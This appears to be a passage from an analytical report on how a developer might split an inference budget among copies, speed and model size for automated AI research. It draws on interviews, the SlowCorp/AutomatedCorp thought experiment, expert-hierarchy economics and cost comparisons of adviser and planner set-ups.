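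Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, but they disagreed widely about how far it could be reduced. If the three kinds of improvement are independent, the first researcher's figures multiply to a speedup of about 1.6 times and the third's to at least 40 times. A four-hour experiment would then take two and a half hours by the first estimate and at most six minutes by the third. If the cycle also includes four hours of thinking, which is now done 30 times as fast, the whole cycle would be three times as fast by the first estimate and at least 34 times as fast by the third. The improvements surely overlap, since an experiment that addresses the wrong question is both badly designed and, as one researcher pointed out, a kind of bug. Still, this disagreement matters much more than exactly how fast the model generates tokens.

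The interviewees' reasons are more informative than their numerical estimates. Only five people were interviewed, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. They were also guessing at the effects of 900 times as much thinking, which nobody has experienced.

Smaller experiments offer the largest potential gain. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, needs a hundredth of the compute. On the same chips, a four-hour experiment could ideally finish in about two and a half minutes. Small experiments are already common, and the interviewees said that writing the code usually takes longer than running them, so fast agents could do many more. But some results don't carry over to larger models. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback, which worked for GPT-3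 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all. Even a fast-thinking researcher could have missed it by running only small experiments.

Better experiment design has a less obvious limit. One interviewee thought the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so choosing well could matter a great deal. Another replied in effect that good researchers already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Current agents have room to improve. In Epoch AI's experiment on inventing a training method, both agents used up runs on near-copies of earlier ones. Removing bugs would help small experiments more than large ones, because researchers usually find bugs at small scale first.

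An agent can also watch a run continuously and stop it once it looks unpromising. If 80 percent of experiments fail and the agent can recognize each failure a quarter of the way through, the average run takes 40 percent of its full length, and the agent can test 2.5 times as many ideas on the same chips. Even if it could spot every failure immediately, it could test at most five times as many, because the successful 20 percent still have to finish. Some changes to training look worse at first but give better results later, so an agent that stops runs too eagerly will discard some good ideas.

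An agent can always think more between runs, but the value of doing so is uncertain. If an experiment's value grows with the fifth root of the thinking behind it, using fifty times as many thinking tokens would make each experiment about 2.2 times as valuable. The single agent that spent 20 hours rebuilding a program gained almost nothing from the second ten hours, when it had no new feedback. Extra thinking is probably more useful when the agent has a new result to explain.

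Finally, an agent can work on other projects while it waits. In the original example, an agent thinking 50 times as fast needs about five minutes per cycle, so it could keep 51 projects going. Each project would still take 4.08 hours per cycle, and the developer would need enough chips to run about 50 experiments at a time. Switching between projects therefore lets one fast agent do the work of many slow ones, but it doesn't speed up a project that depends on a long series of experiments.

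A developer can get much of the same benefit without having agents switch projects, because a waiting agent generates no tokens and the inference chips can serve others. With θ at 10 percent, chips that can generate for 1,000 instances at once could support around 10,000 agents. The main drawback is having to store all the agents' histories. Chang and colleagues found that one long session could use 11 gigabytes of cache, and suggested moving the cache out of the chips' fast memory during long tool calls.

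### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) considers the question in reverse: how much research would suffer if researchers were slower. It compares three hypothetical companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of time and labor.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
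| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Like a frontier company that hired rapidly | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that work 50 times as fast as people for one calendar year. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that speedup, and better coordination accounts for some of the rest, so the AIs would need to think at most about 17 times as fast as a person.

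Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output for the year in at most a tenth of the time. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about 20-fold. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why more labor happens to stop helping at the present amount. Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people and who ask how much faster research would go with researchers like us. If the aliens would be wrong to expect little from that speedup, we may also be wrong to expect little from a further one.

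The argument allows for diminishing returns to extra staff. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's workforce, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. These differences count as equal if λ is 0.7 for the fivefold difference and 0.3 for the 50-fold one.

A twentyfold speedup is far more than the cycle formula would give. If experiments were unchanged and thinking were 50 times as fast, θ would have to be 97 percent to produce it. The guess must therefore also depend on other advantages, such as better researchers, and on changes in how they use experiments. NormalCorp has 2,500 H100s per researcher, while AutomatedCorp has one per researcher throughout its 50 years, so its staff would have to depend much more on thought and small tests. The thought experiment assumes that better algorithms will have made those tests need little compute by then, with a model roughly like GPT-4 needing only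 a week on 100 H100s.

One commenter objected that companies have adapted to the labor and compute they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, more than its staff could readily use. If AI had developed under those conditions from the start, researchers would have automated far more of their experiments and designed training runs to finish in a day. Such a SlowCorp would do much better than one that suddenly lost its time and staff. This seems a serious problem for the tenfold guess, because part of the imagined handicap comes from the sudden change rather than slow thinking. AutomatedCorp would suffer less from a sudden change because it has plenty of time to adapt, but that doesn't fix the tenfold guess.

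Another commenter couldn't set aside the limits on training speed. SlowCorp would have to finish ordinary training runs within its one week, and ten times as many chips don't make a run ten times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to ignore this problem and suggested imagining that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times as fast as normal ones. That makes the comparison fairer, but the instruction is hard to follow. Readers who forget it will overestimate SlowCorp's handicap and therefore AutomatedCorp's advantage.

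Greenblatt and Lifland argue that AI research can proceed with very different mixtures of compute and labor, since its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making labor useless. A commenter replied that the bottleneck is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which has not grown in the same way. Such experiments matter because ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. Another commenter guessed that companies usually test new training methods with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute.

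The authors doubt that small experiments are so uninformative, but they also suggest that AutomatedCorp could avoid the problem by aiming for a smaller final model, trained with about 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousandth of the compute it would otherwise use. They estimate that this would set it back a little over four years in algorithmic progress, which it might soon recover. The commenter agreed that the plan was plausible. Ten million H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed can do about 12,000 training runs of that size in a year, but only 12 that are a thousand times larger. Researchers who could learn what they needed from the smaller runs would have plenty of results to think about. If they needed the larger runs, they would get about one new result a month, no matter how fast they thought.

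## How should strong and weak models share the work?

A developer can use different model sizes for different tasks. In the comparisons of small and large models, the size exponent κ was well below 1 on easy tasks and above 1 on the hardest ones. A small model is therefore a better use of compute for some tasks and a large one for others, but it is hard to know beforehand which tasks suit which model. Companies with human experts have the same problem, and economists have a standard model of how they deal with it.

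### How many workers can one expert support?

In the model that Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers meet problems of varying difficulty. They solve the common ones and pass the rest to an expert, who spends time h on each. If every worker meets one problem per unit of time and passes up a share q of them, one expert can support

n = 1 / (h × q)

workers. With q = 20 percent and h = 0.1, that is 50 workers.

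Suppose the expert can solve 95 percent of all problems. Working alone, the expert would solve 0.95 problems per unit of time. Helping 50 workers raises the share they solve from 80 to 95 percent, which adds 7.5 problems in the same time. The table shows how this gain changes when communication takes less time or workers become more able.

| | h | Share passed up | Workers per expert | Problems the expert adds |
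|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 20% | 50 | 7.5 |
| Cheaper communication | 0.05 | 20% | 100 | 15 |
| More able workers | 0.1 | 10% | 100 | 5 |
| Both | 0.05 | 10% | 200 | 10 |

Either change doubles the number of workers an expert can support. But when the workers are more able, they pass only the hardest problems to the expert. This expert fails to solve half of those, so it adds less than before.

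Workers in the model also choose how much to learn. When asking gets easier, they learn less and ask more, which cancels part of the gain. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005; published as an article in 2006) adds market wages and people of differing skill. The less skilled then learn less than they would alone, because they can ask someone, while the most skilled learn more, because a large team lets them use their knowledge many times. This widens the knowledge gap between workers and experts.

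*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this economy. If the AI knows about as much as human workers do, it takes over routine work and the best human experts help it with the problems it can't solve. If it knows as much as the experts, the least knowledgeable people turn to it for help. The paper also finds that total output is higher when the AI can do the work as well as give advice than when it can only give advice. So the best role for an AI system depends on how its ability compares with everyone else's, and a developer who fixes that role in advance loses some output.

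### What changes when experts can be copied?

Three assumptions of these models fail for an all-AI workforce. The first is that learning is costly for each worker, but new copies of a model need no training. Better instructions can be given to every copy just as easily. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes tuning a customer-support agent. Anthropic's Opus 5 got 98.9 percent of the training cases right at 2.6 cents each, while the cheaper Sonnet 5 got 88.9 percent right at 1 cent each. After Claude read the failures and added some rules to the prompt, Sonnet matched Opus at no extra cost.

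Expert time isn't scarce in the same way either. Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is abundant and human time is limited, but a developer with an inference budget is limited by compute and can start a second copy of the expert model whenever the first is busy. Finally, competition for the best human experts drives up their wages, whereas a buyer can usually get more tokens from the strongest model at the posted price.

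A hierarchy of models still makes sense because a larger model uses more compute every time it runs. Suppose the strong model uses four times as much compute per unit of time as the weak one. In the earlier example, the 50 weak workers and their strong expert use 54 units, compared with 200 for 50 copies of the strong model. Both teams solve 95 percent of the problems. If the workers asked the expert for help twice as often, adding a second expert would raise the total only to 58.

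That leaves just 7 percent of the money for the strong model. A different model of human research suggests a much larger share. In Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* (2026), a laboratory's output is

C^(1 − β) × X^β

where C is the leader's judgment, X is the amount of work the team carries out and β is how much the work counts. The leader has a fixed amount of attention, so cheaper AI labor enlarges the laboratory with diminishing returns. At Fourie's benchmark values, the number of human team members keeps rising until AI does about 93 percent of the tasks that it could eventually take over, and then falls. If a developer could also buy copies of the leader, it would get the most output by spending a share 1 − β of its budget on them. With Fourie's benchmark β of 0.6, that is 40 percent, and the range Fourie considers plausible gives 20 to 60 percent.

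The two answers differ because Garicano's expert deals only with failures, while Fourie's leader directs every project. Research probably needs both kinds of help, and more direction than most office work does. But Fourie assumed these values for human laboratories rather than estimating them for AI, so the 40 percent is only an illustration.

### Trying the small model first

The simplest way to combine two models is to let the small one try each task and call the large one only if it fails. If a run of the small model costs a share r of a run of the large one and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost in large-model runs is

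r + (1 − p)

The average cost is below 1 when p > r, so a small model at a quarter of the large model's price saves money if it succeeds more than 25 percent of the time. The average cost is 0.75 at a 50 percent success rate and 0.45 at 80 percent.

Zhou and colleagues tested two GLM models on software issues. The small model has to solve about 17 percent of the issues for trying it first to cost no more than using only the large one. Trying the small model first would cut the cost by 45 percent for issues that take an engineer under 15 minutes and by 19 percent for those that take 15 minutes to an hour, but raise it by 15 percent for longer ones.

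This rule assumes that both models use the same number of tokens and that checking is free and perfect. If the small model needs twice as many tokens, the break-even success rate doubles to 50 percent. It may well need more, since Anthropic's *Claude models explained* notes that more capable models often take fewer turns and think for less time. If each check costs a tenth as much as a run of the large model, the break-even rate rises by another ten points.

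An imperfect checker can make the arrangement look better than it is. Suppose the small model succeeds 60 percent of the time and the checker passes every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. The average cost falls from 0.65 with a perfect checker to 0.57 because some failures never reach the large model, but 8 percent of all tasks end with a wrong answer. UT Austin course slides on controlling AI costs recommend adding up all costs, including human review and rework, and dividing by the number of results that pass.

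Trying the small model first can also take longer than using the large one alone. If both models take equally long per task, each failure doubles the time spent on that task. If the small model is twice as fast, it has to succeed on at least half the tasks to avoid slowing the work down.

### Do weak models know when to ask?

Garicano's workers know when they are stuck, but a language model may give a wrong answer confidently. Suppose workers fail on 20 percent of problems and notice only half of these failures. They pass only 10 percent of their problems to an expert, so one expert can support 100 workers instead of 50. The team looks twice as efficient, but one problem in ten goes wrong without the expert knowing. So when one expert can support many workers, the workers may be very able, or they may be failing to ask for help when they need it.

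Anthropic sells a tool that lets a cheaper model do the whole task and consult a stronger one, which reads the work so far and replies with a plan or a correction. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its adviser scored 2.7 points higher on a multilingual set of software issues than Sonnet alone, and cost 11.9 percent less per task. Advice can lower the total cost if it prevents enough false starts. But Sonnet had thinking turned on when it worked alone and off when it had an adviser, and only the version with an adviser had a special prompt, so the adviser may not account for all of the difference.

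The gain was much larger for Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, an Opus adviser raised Haiku's score from 19.7 to 41.2 percent. Sonnet alone scored about 58 percent, but Haiku with its adviser cost only 15 percent as much. By the break-even rule, a developer that could check the answers should have Haiku and its adviser try first, because their 41 percent success rate is higher than their 15 percent relative cost. Passing their failures to Sonnet would then cost about a quarter less than using Sonnet for every question.

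A later pairing used a stronger adviser. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Sonnet 5, consulting Fable 5 about once per task, reached about 92 percent of Fable's own score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, at 63 percent of the cost. Sonnet's tokens cost a fifth as much as Fable's, so with equal token use, Sonnet's share would have cost only 20 percent as much as Fable alone. A single consultation is unlikely to account for all of the other 43 points. Sonnet probably needed many more tokens than Fable would have, a difference the simple rule leaves out.

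The pair solved about 46 percent more tasks per dollar than Fable. That is useful if the developer has plenty of tasks and doesn't mind which ones get solved. A developer who also needs the remaining 8 percent has to give the failed tasks to Fable. Running the pair first then saves money only if Fable alone would solve more than about 68 percent of all the tasks.

*Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) compares several arrangements by having each decide the same ten claims at an invented car insurer, using a long manual. Each arrangement went through the claims twice.

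| Set-up | Correct out of 10, each trial | Cost per claim, cents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, high effort | 10, 10 | 15 |
| Opus 5, low effort | 10, 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 10, 10 | 5.0 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 9, 8 | 5.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7, 4 | 1.9 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus adviser | 8, 8 | 6.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus adviser | 9, 7 | 11 |
| Haiku agents gather facts, Sonnet 5 decides | 9, 9 | 1.9 |
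| Sonnet 5, medium effort, better caching | 10, 10 | 2.3 |

Sonnet at medium effort made no mistakes and cost less than either pair with an adviser, so neither pair was worth using. The weaker models were right whenever they asked about a claim, and their mistakes were on borderline claims that they decided without asking. Lehrburger concludes that recognizing a hard case takes the judgment the weak model lacks, and suggests using an outside signal, such as the size of the payout, to decide when it must ask. Ten claims are too few for a firm ranking (Haiku alone went from seven correct to four with nothing changed), but the pattern of errors makes sense.

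Developers can push a weak model to consult its adviser more often, with mixed results. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation reports that a short reminder raised Haiku's success rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly hurt Opus. Stronger instructions to consult the adviser before changing any file raised Haiku's success rate on coding by about 7.5 points, but similar instructions lowered it by about 4 points on web research. On tasks where the model would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later to ask, a reminder on the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the adviser had so little information at that stage.

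Asking also costs more than the reply alone. The adviser typically writes 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, most of them private thinking, but it first has to read the worker's entire history from the beginning because, as Martin explains, models can't share a cache. At the prices Lehrburger lists, Opus 5 would charge 70 cents to read 140,000 tokens and about 4 cents to reply. A step in which Sonnet 5 reads the same history from its cache and writes 1,000 tokens costs just under 4 cents, so one consultation costs as much as about twenty of the worker's steps. In Garicano's terms, h is small when a worker asks early and grows as the history gets longer. Caching the adviser's reading for later calls saves money only from about the third consultation.

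### A strong planner with weaker workers

In the opposite design, the strong model breaks the task into parts, gives each one to a cheaper model and combines the results. This design doesn't rely on the cheaper models to detect what is hard, and each of them starts with a short, clear request instead of a long history.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the best-known example. Opus 4 planned a search, and Sonnet 4 agents carried out the parts in parallel. On Anthropic's own research questions, this system scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Opus 4 agent. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among its agents and found the answer, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

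Much of that gain may have come from spending more tokens. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), a blog post about the system, quotes the company's figures that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many. The team therefore used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores on BrowseComp. If four fifths of the team's tokens came from Sonnet at a fifth of Opus's price, the team cost about a third more than the single agent. That would be a good price for such a gain, but we can't tell how much of it came from mixing models. A team of only Opus agents might have done better still, or a single agent might have matched the team by using more tokens.

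The Decoder reports that a Fable 5 planner with Sonnet 5 workers got 96 percent of the score Fable got alone on BrowseComp, at 46 percent of the cost, or about twice as many correct answers per dollar. This is hard to compare with the adviser pair's 92 percent at 63 percent of the cost, because that pair was tested on software tasks and web searches are easy to divide. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes Anthropic's 2025 warning that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel, and that agents were not yet good at delegating to each other in real time.

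Delegation also loses information. In Lehrburger's test, five Haiku agents gathered the facts about each claim and one Sonnet call decided it, using a short list of rules in place of the manual. This was one of the two cheapest set-ups, but it wrongly denied the same claim in both trials. The driver had no permission to use the car, which normally rules out payment, but he was the policyholder's son and lived at home. The short list left out the manual's exception for this. The Haiku agents had reported the relevant facts, so the mistake came from the summary of the rules. A research planner told only that an experiment "showed no improvement" could similarly miss a bug that is obvious from the log.

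The saving from delegation also depends on how efficiently the developer runs the strong model alone. At first, Sonnet alone cost more than twice as much as the team, but that included processing the manual again for every claim. Once Lehrburger cached the manual across claims, Sonnet alone cost 2.3 cents, only about 20 percent more than the team, and got everything right.

### Choosing a model before the work starts

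A router sends each task straight to the model that seems suitable, which avoids spending compute on failed attempts. Garicano's model leaves this option out because it assumes that matching problems to the right person is costly and that a problem's difficulty becomes clear only when someone tries it.

We can calculate the value of a router in a simple case where half the tasks are routine and half are hard. The weak model solves 90 percent of the routine tasks and 10 percent of the hard ones. The strong model solves every task but costs four times as much, and the router is free.

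| Policy | Average cost, in strong-model runs | Tasks that end wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | 1.00 | 0% |
| Weak model first, perfect checker | 0.75 | 0% |
| Perfect router and perfect checker | 0.68 | 0% |
| Router right 80% of the time, perfect checker | 0.76 | 0% |
| Router right 80% of the time, no checker | 0.63 | 13% |

With a perfect checker, a perfect router saves only another tenth of the compute, and a router that is right 80 percent of the time does no better than trying the weak model first on every task. On a hard task, a router can save at most the compute used in the weak model's failed attempt, which is hardly worth the trouble if the weak model uses a hundredth as much compute as the strong one.

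A router is more useful when nobody can easily check the answer, because the first choice of model is then final. In research, a failed attempt can also waste an experiment, which may cost far more than the tokens. The router doesn't need to be a strong model. Checking whether a task has automatic tests, or how long a similar task took, might be enough to separate most routine work from the rest.

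Effort settings offer another way to match spending to difficulty. According to Martin, Fable 5 scored 11.5 percent on the hardest FrontierCode tasks at low effort, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9 percent at maximum effort, for $19 per task. On some Claude models, a developer can change the setting during a task without losing the cache, so one strong model can handle easy steps at low effort and difficult ones at high effort, with no second model to brief. Every token it reads is still billed at the strong model's price, so a long routine task remains cheaper with a weaker model.

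### When does a mixed workforce win?

All of this assumes that the strong model can do everything the weak one can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that two kinds of agent can together solve problems that neither could solve alone. The paper is about people and machines, but notes that its framework could also describe two types of AI. Daily Dose of Data Science's *Advisor strategy in agents* describes an example in which researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to advise much stronger ones. The advice raised GPT-5's score on a tax-filing test from 31.2 to 53.6 percent. On software tasks, it cut the number of steps Gemini 3 Pro took from 31.7 to 26.3 without changing how many tasks it solved. The small model had been trained on this kind of work, so it presumably had knowledge of the task that the larger ones lacked. Developers could use the same approach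 to give a general model specialized knowledge of their own code and past experiments.

For most work, though, a mix of strong and weak models is worth using only if it costs less. It seems most likely to save money when the strong model can hand over large pieces of routine work and get back short results that someone can check, as in searching documents or writing code that has good tests. Before building such a system, a developer should try the strong model at low effort and a mid-sized model with good instructions and caching. In Lehrburger's test, the mid-sized model got every claim right at the lowest cost.

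In AI research, the best division of work also depends on the cost of experiments. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to prepare an experiment, each time reading 140,000 tokens of cached history and writing 1,000 tokens. At the August prices, this costs about $19 with Fable 5 and $4 with Sonnet 5. The experiment then uses eight H100s for ten hours at $2 an hour each, which costs $160. Even if a useful result is worth only that $160, the $15 saved by using Sonnet is lost once Sonnet lowers the chance of a useful result by about ten percentage points. A 74-cent consultation with Opus before the run would pay for itself if it raised that chance by half a percentage point.

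A test that takes 1.4 minutes on the same chips costs under 40 cents. Tokens then make up almost all of the expense, so a developer can afford to let a cheap model make mistakes and try again. Strong models are therefore most useful for deciding which long experiments to run and interpreting the results, while weaker ones are best used where a quick test can catch their errors.

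## Which division of the budget yields the most research?

To compare copies, speed and model size all at once, a developer needs a formula for research output. The simplest one that uses the exponents λ and κ is

research per hour ∝ n^λ × s × N^κ

In this formula, n copies do n^λ times as much work as one, a copy that runs twice as fast does twice as much work, and each copy's productivity grows with model size N. The budget identity, n × s × c = B, limits what the developer can buy. The break-even values below follow from these two formulas and are only as reliable as the estimates of λ and κ, which are rough.

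### When is more speed worth its price?

Suppose the developer makes every copy 1 percent faster. The price per token rises by ε percent, so the budget supports about 1 + ε percent fewer copies, which reduces research by λ(1 + ε) percent. The extra speed pays as long as this loss is smaller than the 1 percent gain, so the developer should buy speed until

ε = 1/λ − 1

At λ = 0.5, that means buying speed until a further 1 percent increase in speed raises the price per token by 1 percent. The limit is a 1.5 percent price increase at λ = 0.4 and a 0.43 percent increase at λ = 0.7. If copies lose nothing by working in parallel (λ = 1), the developer should never pay extra for speed.

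The same rule applies to a choice between two service tiers. The faster tier yields more research if λ is below 1/(1 + ε), where ε is the average elasticity between the two tiers.

| Choice | Speed multiple | Price or cost multiple | Speed pays if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5 | 6 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI Fast mode, advertised speed | 2.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI Fast mode, measured speed | 1.6 | 2 | 0.40 |
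| OpenAI Ultrafast | 8 | 6 | 0.54 |
| Ultrafast on GPT-6.2 Astra until February 28, 2027 | 8 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Dean's two extremes for 2027 | 30 | 15 | 0.56 |
| SemiAnalysis configuration, slow end to fast end | 10 | 30 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 37 to 67 tokens per second | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 67 to 98 tokens per second | 1.5 | 6.2 | 0.17 |

The rough estimates of λ from teams of agents range from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.8, none of these purchases is worthwhile. At 0.5, OpenAI's tiers are worth buying if they reach their advertised speeds, but a developer running its own chips would get less research done by running faster instances on any of the measured hardware curves.

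The best choice is often between the extremes, so comparing only those two can be misleading. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, a company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. On Dean's assumptions, the same chips could run 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens per second or 4,000 copies at 1,350. Running 300,000 copies produces the most research of the three options for any λ between about 0.41 and 0.92.

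The formula gives another way to check Erdil's estimate of how much customers value speed. If a token's value is proportional to s^α, then α corresponds to 1/λ − 1. Erdil's α of 3 implies a λ of 0.25, which is lower than any of the three estimates from teams of agents. So even if Erdil's estimate is right for customers in general, it probably overstates the value of speed in research.

### An example with $10,000 an hour

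Suppose a developer has $10,000 an hour to spend on GPT-6.2 Astra, which in standard service costs $40 per million output tokens and runs at an assumed 50 tokens per second. Fast mode costs twice as much for 2.5 times the speed, and Ultrafast costs six times as much for an assumed eight times the speed. The last four rows compare research output, with standard service set to 100.

| | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast |
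|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one copy per hour | $7.20 | $36 | $346 |
| Copies | 1,389 | 278 | 29 |
| Research if λ = 0.4 | 100 | 131 | 170 |
| Research if λ = 0.55 | 100 | 103 | 95 |
| Research if λ = 0.7 | 100 | 81 | 53 |
| Research if λ = 1 | 100 | 50 | 17 |

Ultrafast is best at λ = 0.4 and standard service at λ = 0.7. At either value, choosing the other one loses over 40 percent of the possible research. Fast mode is best only when λ is between about 0.51 and 0.57, but it yields at most about a quarter less research than the best option anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. A developer who knows only that λ is in that wider range might therefore reasonably choose fast mode.

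The example leaves out input tokens, which research agents use in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. On GPT-6 Astra, a cached input token costs a fiftieth as much as an output token. If all the input were cached, the standard budget would support about 1,200, 930 or 390 copies, respectively, instead of 1,389. But OpenAI's faster tiers raise the price of input by the same multiple as output, so the number of copies falls by the same proportion on every tier and the break-even values of λ don't change.

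The example also assumes that the same λ applies from 29 copies to 1,389, although the returns to extra copies probably fall as a team grows. And it assumes that agents never wait for anything.

### Paying for agents that wait

If agents spend only a fraction θ of a research cycle generating tokens, the best speed to run them at depends on how much of the compute budget an agent takes up while waiting.

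A customer who pays by the token pays nothing while an agent waits. With 1 percent more speed, each agent completes θ percent more cycles, and each cycle's tokens cost ε percent more. The budget therefore supports θ + ε percent fewer agents, and the developer should buy speed until

ε = θ(1/λ − 1)

If each agent keeps its chips while it waits, as it might on a rented server with no other work, the budget supports 1 + ε percent fewer agents. The condition becomes

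ε = θ/λ − 1

The table shows the value of λ below which each faster tier is worth using. The thinking shares are the earlier estimates for knowledge work (88 percent), developers' own use of coding agents (41 percent) and machine-learning experiments (10 percent), all at standard speed.

| Thinking share | Fast, waiting is free | Ultrafast, waiting is free | Fast, agents keep chips | Ultrafast, agents keep chips |
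|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 88% | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 41% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

For agents that spend 90 percent of their time on experiments, neither tier is worth buying at any plausible λ. Even for ordinary coding work, λ would have to be lower than any of the estimates from teams of agents for either to be worth buying. The case for fast copies therefore applies only to work that is mostly thinking, unless fast agents use their speed to design better or smaller experiments.

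When waiting agents keep their chips and θ is less than λ, the second condition gives a negative ε. The developer should then choose slower service even if the price per token stays the same. For example, if λ is 0.5 and θ is 10 percent, halving the speed lets the budget support twice as many agents. They count as 41 percent more labor, while each cycle takes only 10 percent longer, so research rises by 29 percent if there are enough chips for the extra experiments.

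Customers who pay by the token can accept slower service at a discount. At half price, they get more research from the same budget if their cycles become less than 2^(λ/(1 − λ)) times as long. That limit is five times at λ = 0.7, but only 1.6 times at λ = 0.4. A cycle with many dependent steps could easily exceed either limit, so the discounts are better suited to single requests between long runs, such as asking a model to analyze a finished experiment.

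### When is a larger model worth its price?

If a larger model costs four times as much per token at the same speed, the developer can run only a quarter as many copies on the same budget. The larger model then yields more research only if each copy is more than 4^λ times as productive. If price is proportional to size, this holds when κ is greater than λ.

Larger models also tend to run more slowly. By Erdil's rule for models that use all their parameters for every token, the attainable speed falls with the square root of size. If a larger model's cost curve has the same shape but is shifted to lower speeds by this rule, the best speed also falls with the square root of size. The larger model then wins when

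κ > (1 + λ)/2

This condition assumes that agents think all the time. An agent that mostly waits for experiments loses little by thinking slowly. If waiting uses no inference compute, the general condition is κ > λ + θ(1 − λ)/2, where θ is the share of time an agent spends thinking.

| λ | Productivity needed at 4 times the price, same speed | κ needed, same speed | κ needed, slower model, no waiting | κ needed, slower model, 10% thinking |
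|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4 times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The estimates of κ for research, about 0.7 to 1.2, are above most of these thresholds. For the routine coding tasks in the comparison of GLM models, κ was 0.2 to 0.4, which doesn't exceed any of them. The last column suggests that long experiments strengthen the case for a larger model and weaken the case for a faster one.

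The same $10,000 an hour would buy 5,556 standard copies of GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs a quarter as much as Astra. If Sol's Fast mode also costs double per token for 2.5 times the speed, the budget would buy 1,111 Fast copies, close to the 1,389 standard copies of Astra it would buy. The developer can therefore choose between a faster model and a more capable one for a similar number of copies. If Sol spent all its time thinking, Astra would have to be 2.1 times as productive at equal speed to match Fast Sol when λ is 0.7, and 2.3 times as productive when λ is 0.4. If only 41 percent of Sol's time at standard speed went to thinking, Fast mode would speed up its cycles by only a third, and Astra would need a much smaller advantage.

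Losses from parallel work also make extra experts in a sparse model more attractive. With short histories and 128 instances sharing the weights, doubling DeepSeek-V3's experts isn't worthwhile if copies lose nothing by working in parallel. But at λ = 0.4, each copy needs to be only 25 percent more productive to make up for having fewer copies, and the low estimate of the gain is 27 percent.

### What if research doesn't follow the formula?

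A constant λ is convenient, but other assumptions about research can lead to a different choice.

| Assumption about research | Best use of the inference budget | In the $10,000 example |
|---|---|---|
| Copies lose nothing in parallel | The cheapest tokens, however slow | Standard, or a discounted service |
| Constant λ | Speed until ε = 1/λ − 1 | Ultrafast at λ = 0.4, standard at 0.7 |
| A fixed share of the work is serial | More speed when the serial share is larger | Standard below 0.12%, Fast up to 1%, Ultrafast above |
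| A ceiling on useful copies | Enough copies to reach the ceiling, then speed or size | With a ceiling of 100, about 80 Fast copies and 20 Ultrafast |
| A minimum level of ability | A model that can do the work, then speed or copies | Astra, if Sol can't do the work at all |
| Each experiment needs a fixed amount of labor | Enough labor to keep the experiment chips busy | Spend less than $10,000 if the chips are already busy |

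The thresholds in the third row, which uses Amdahl's law, are low because even 1 percent of serial work leaves most copies idle when more than a thousand work on one project. But a developer with ten equally valuable projects could divide the copies among them, which would raise both thresholds roughly tenfold. The right choice therefore depends on both how many good projects the developer has and how well the work on each can be split among copies.

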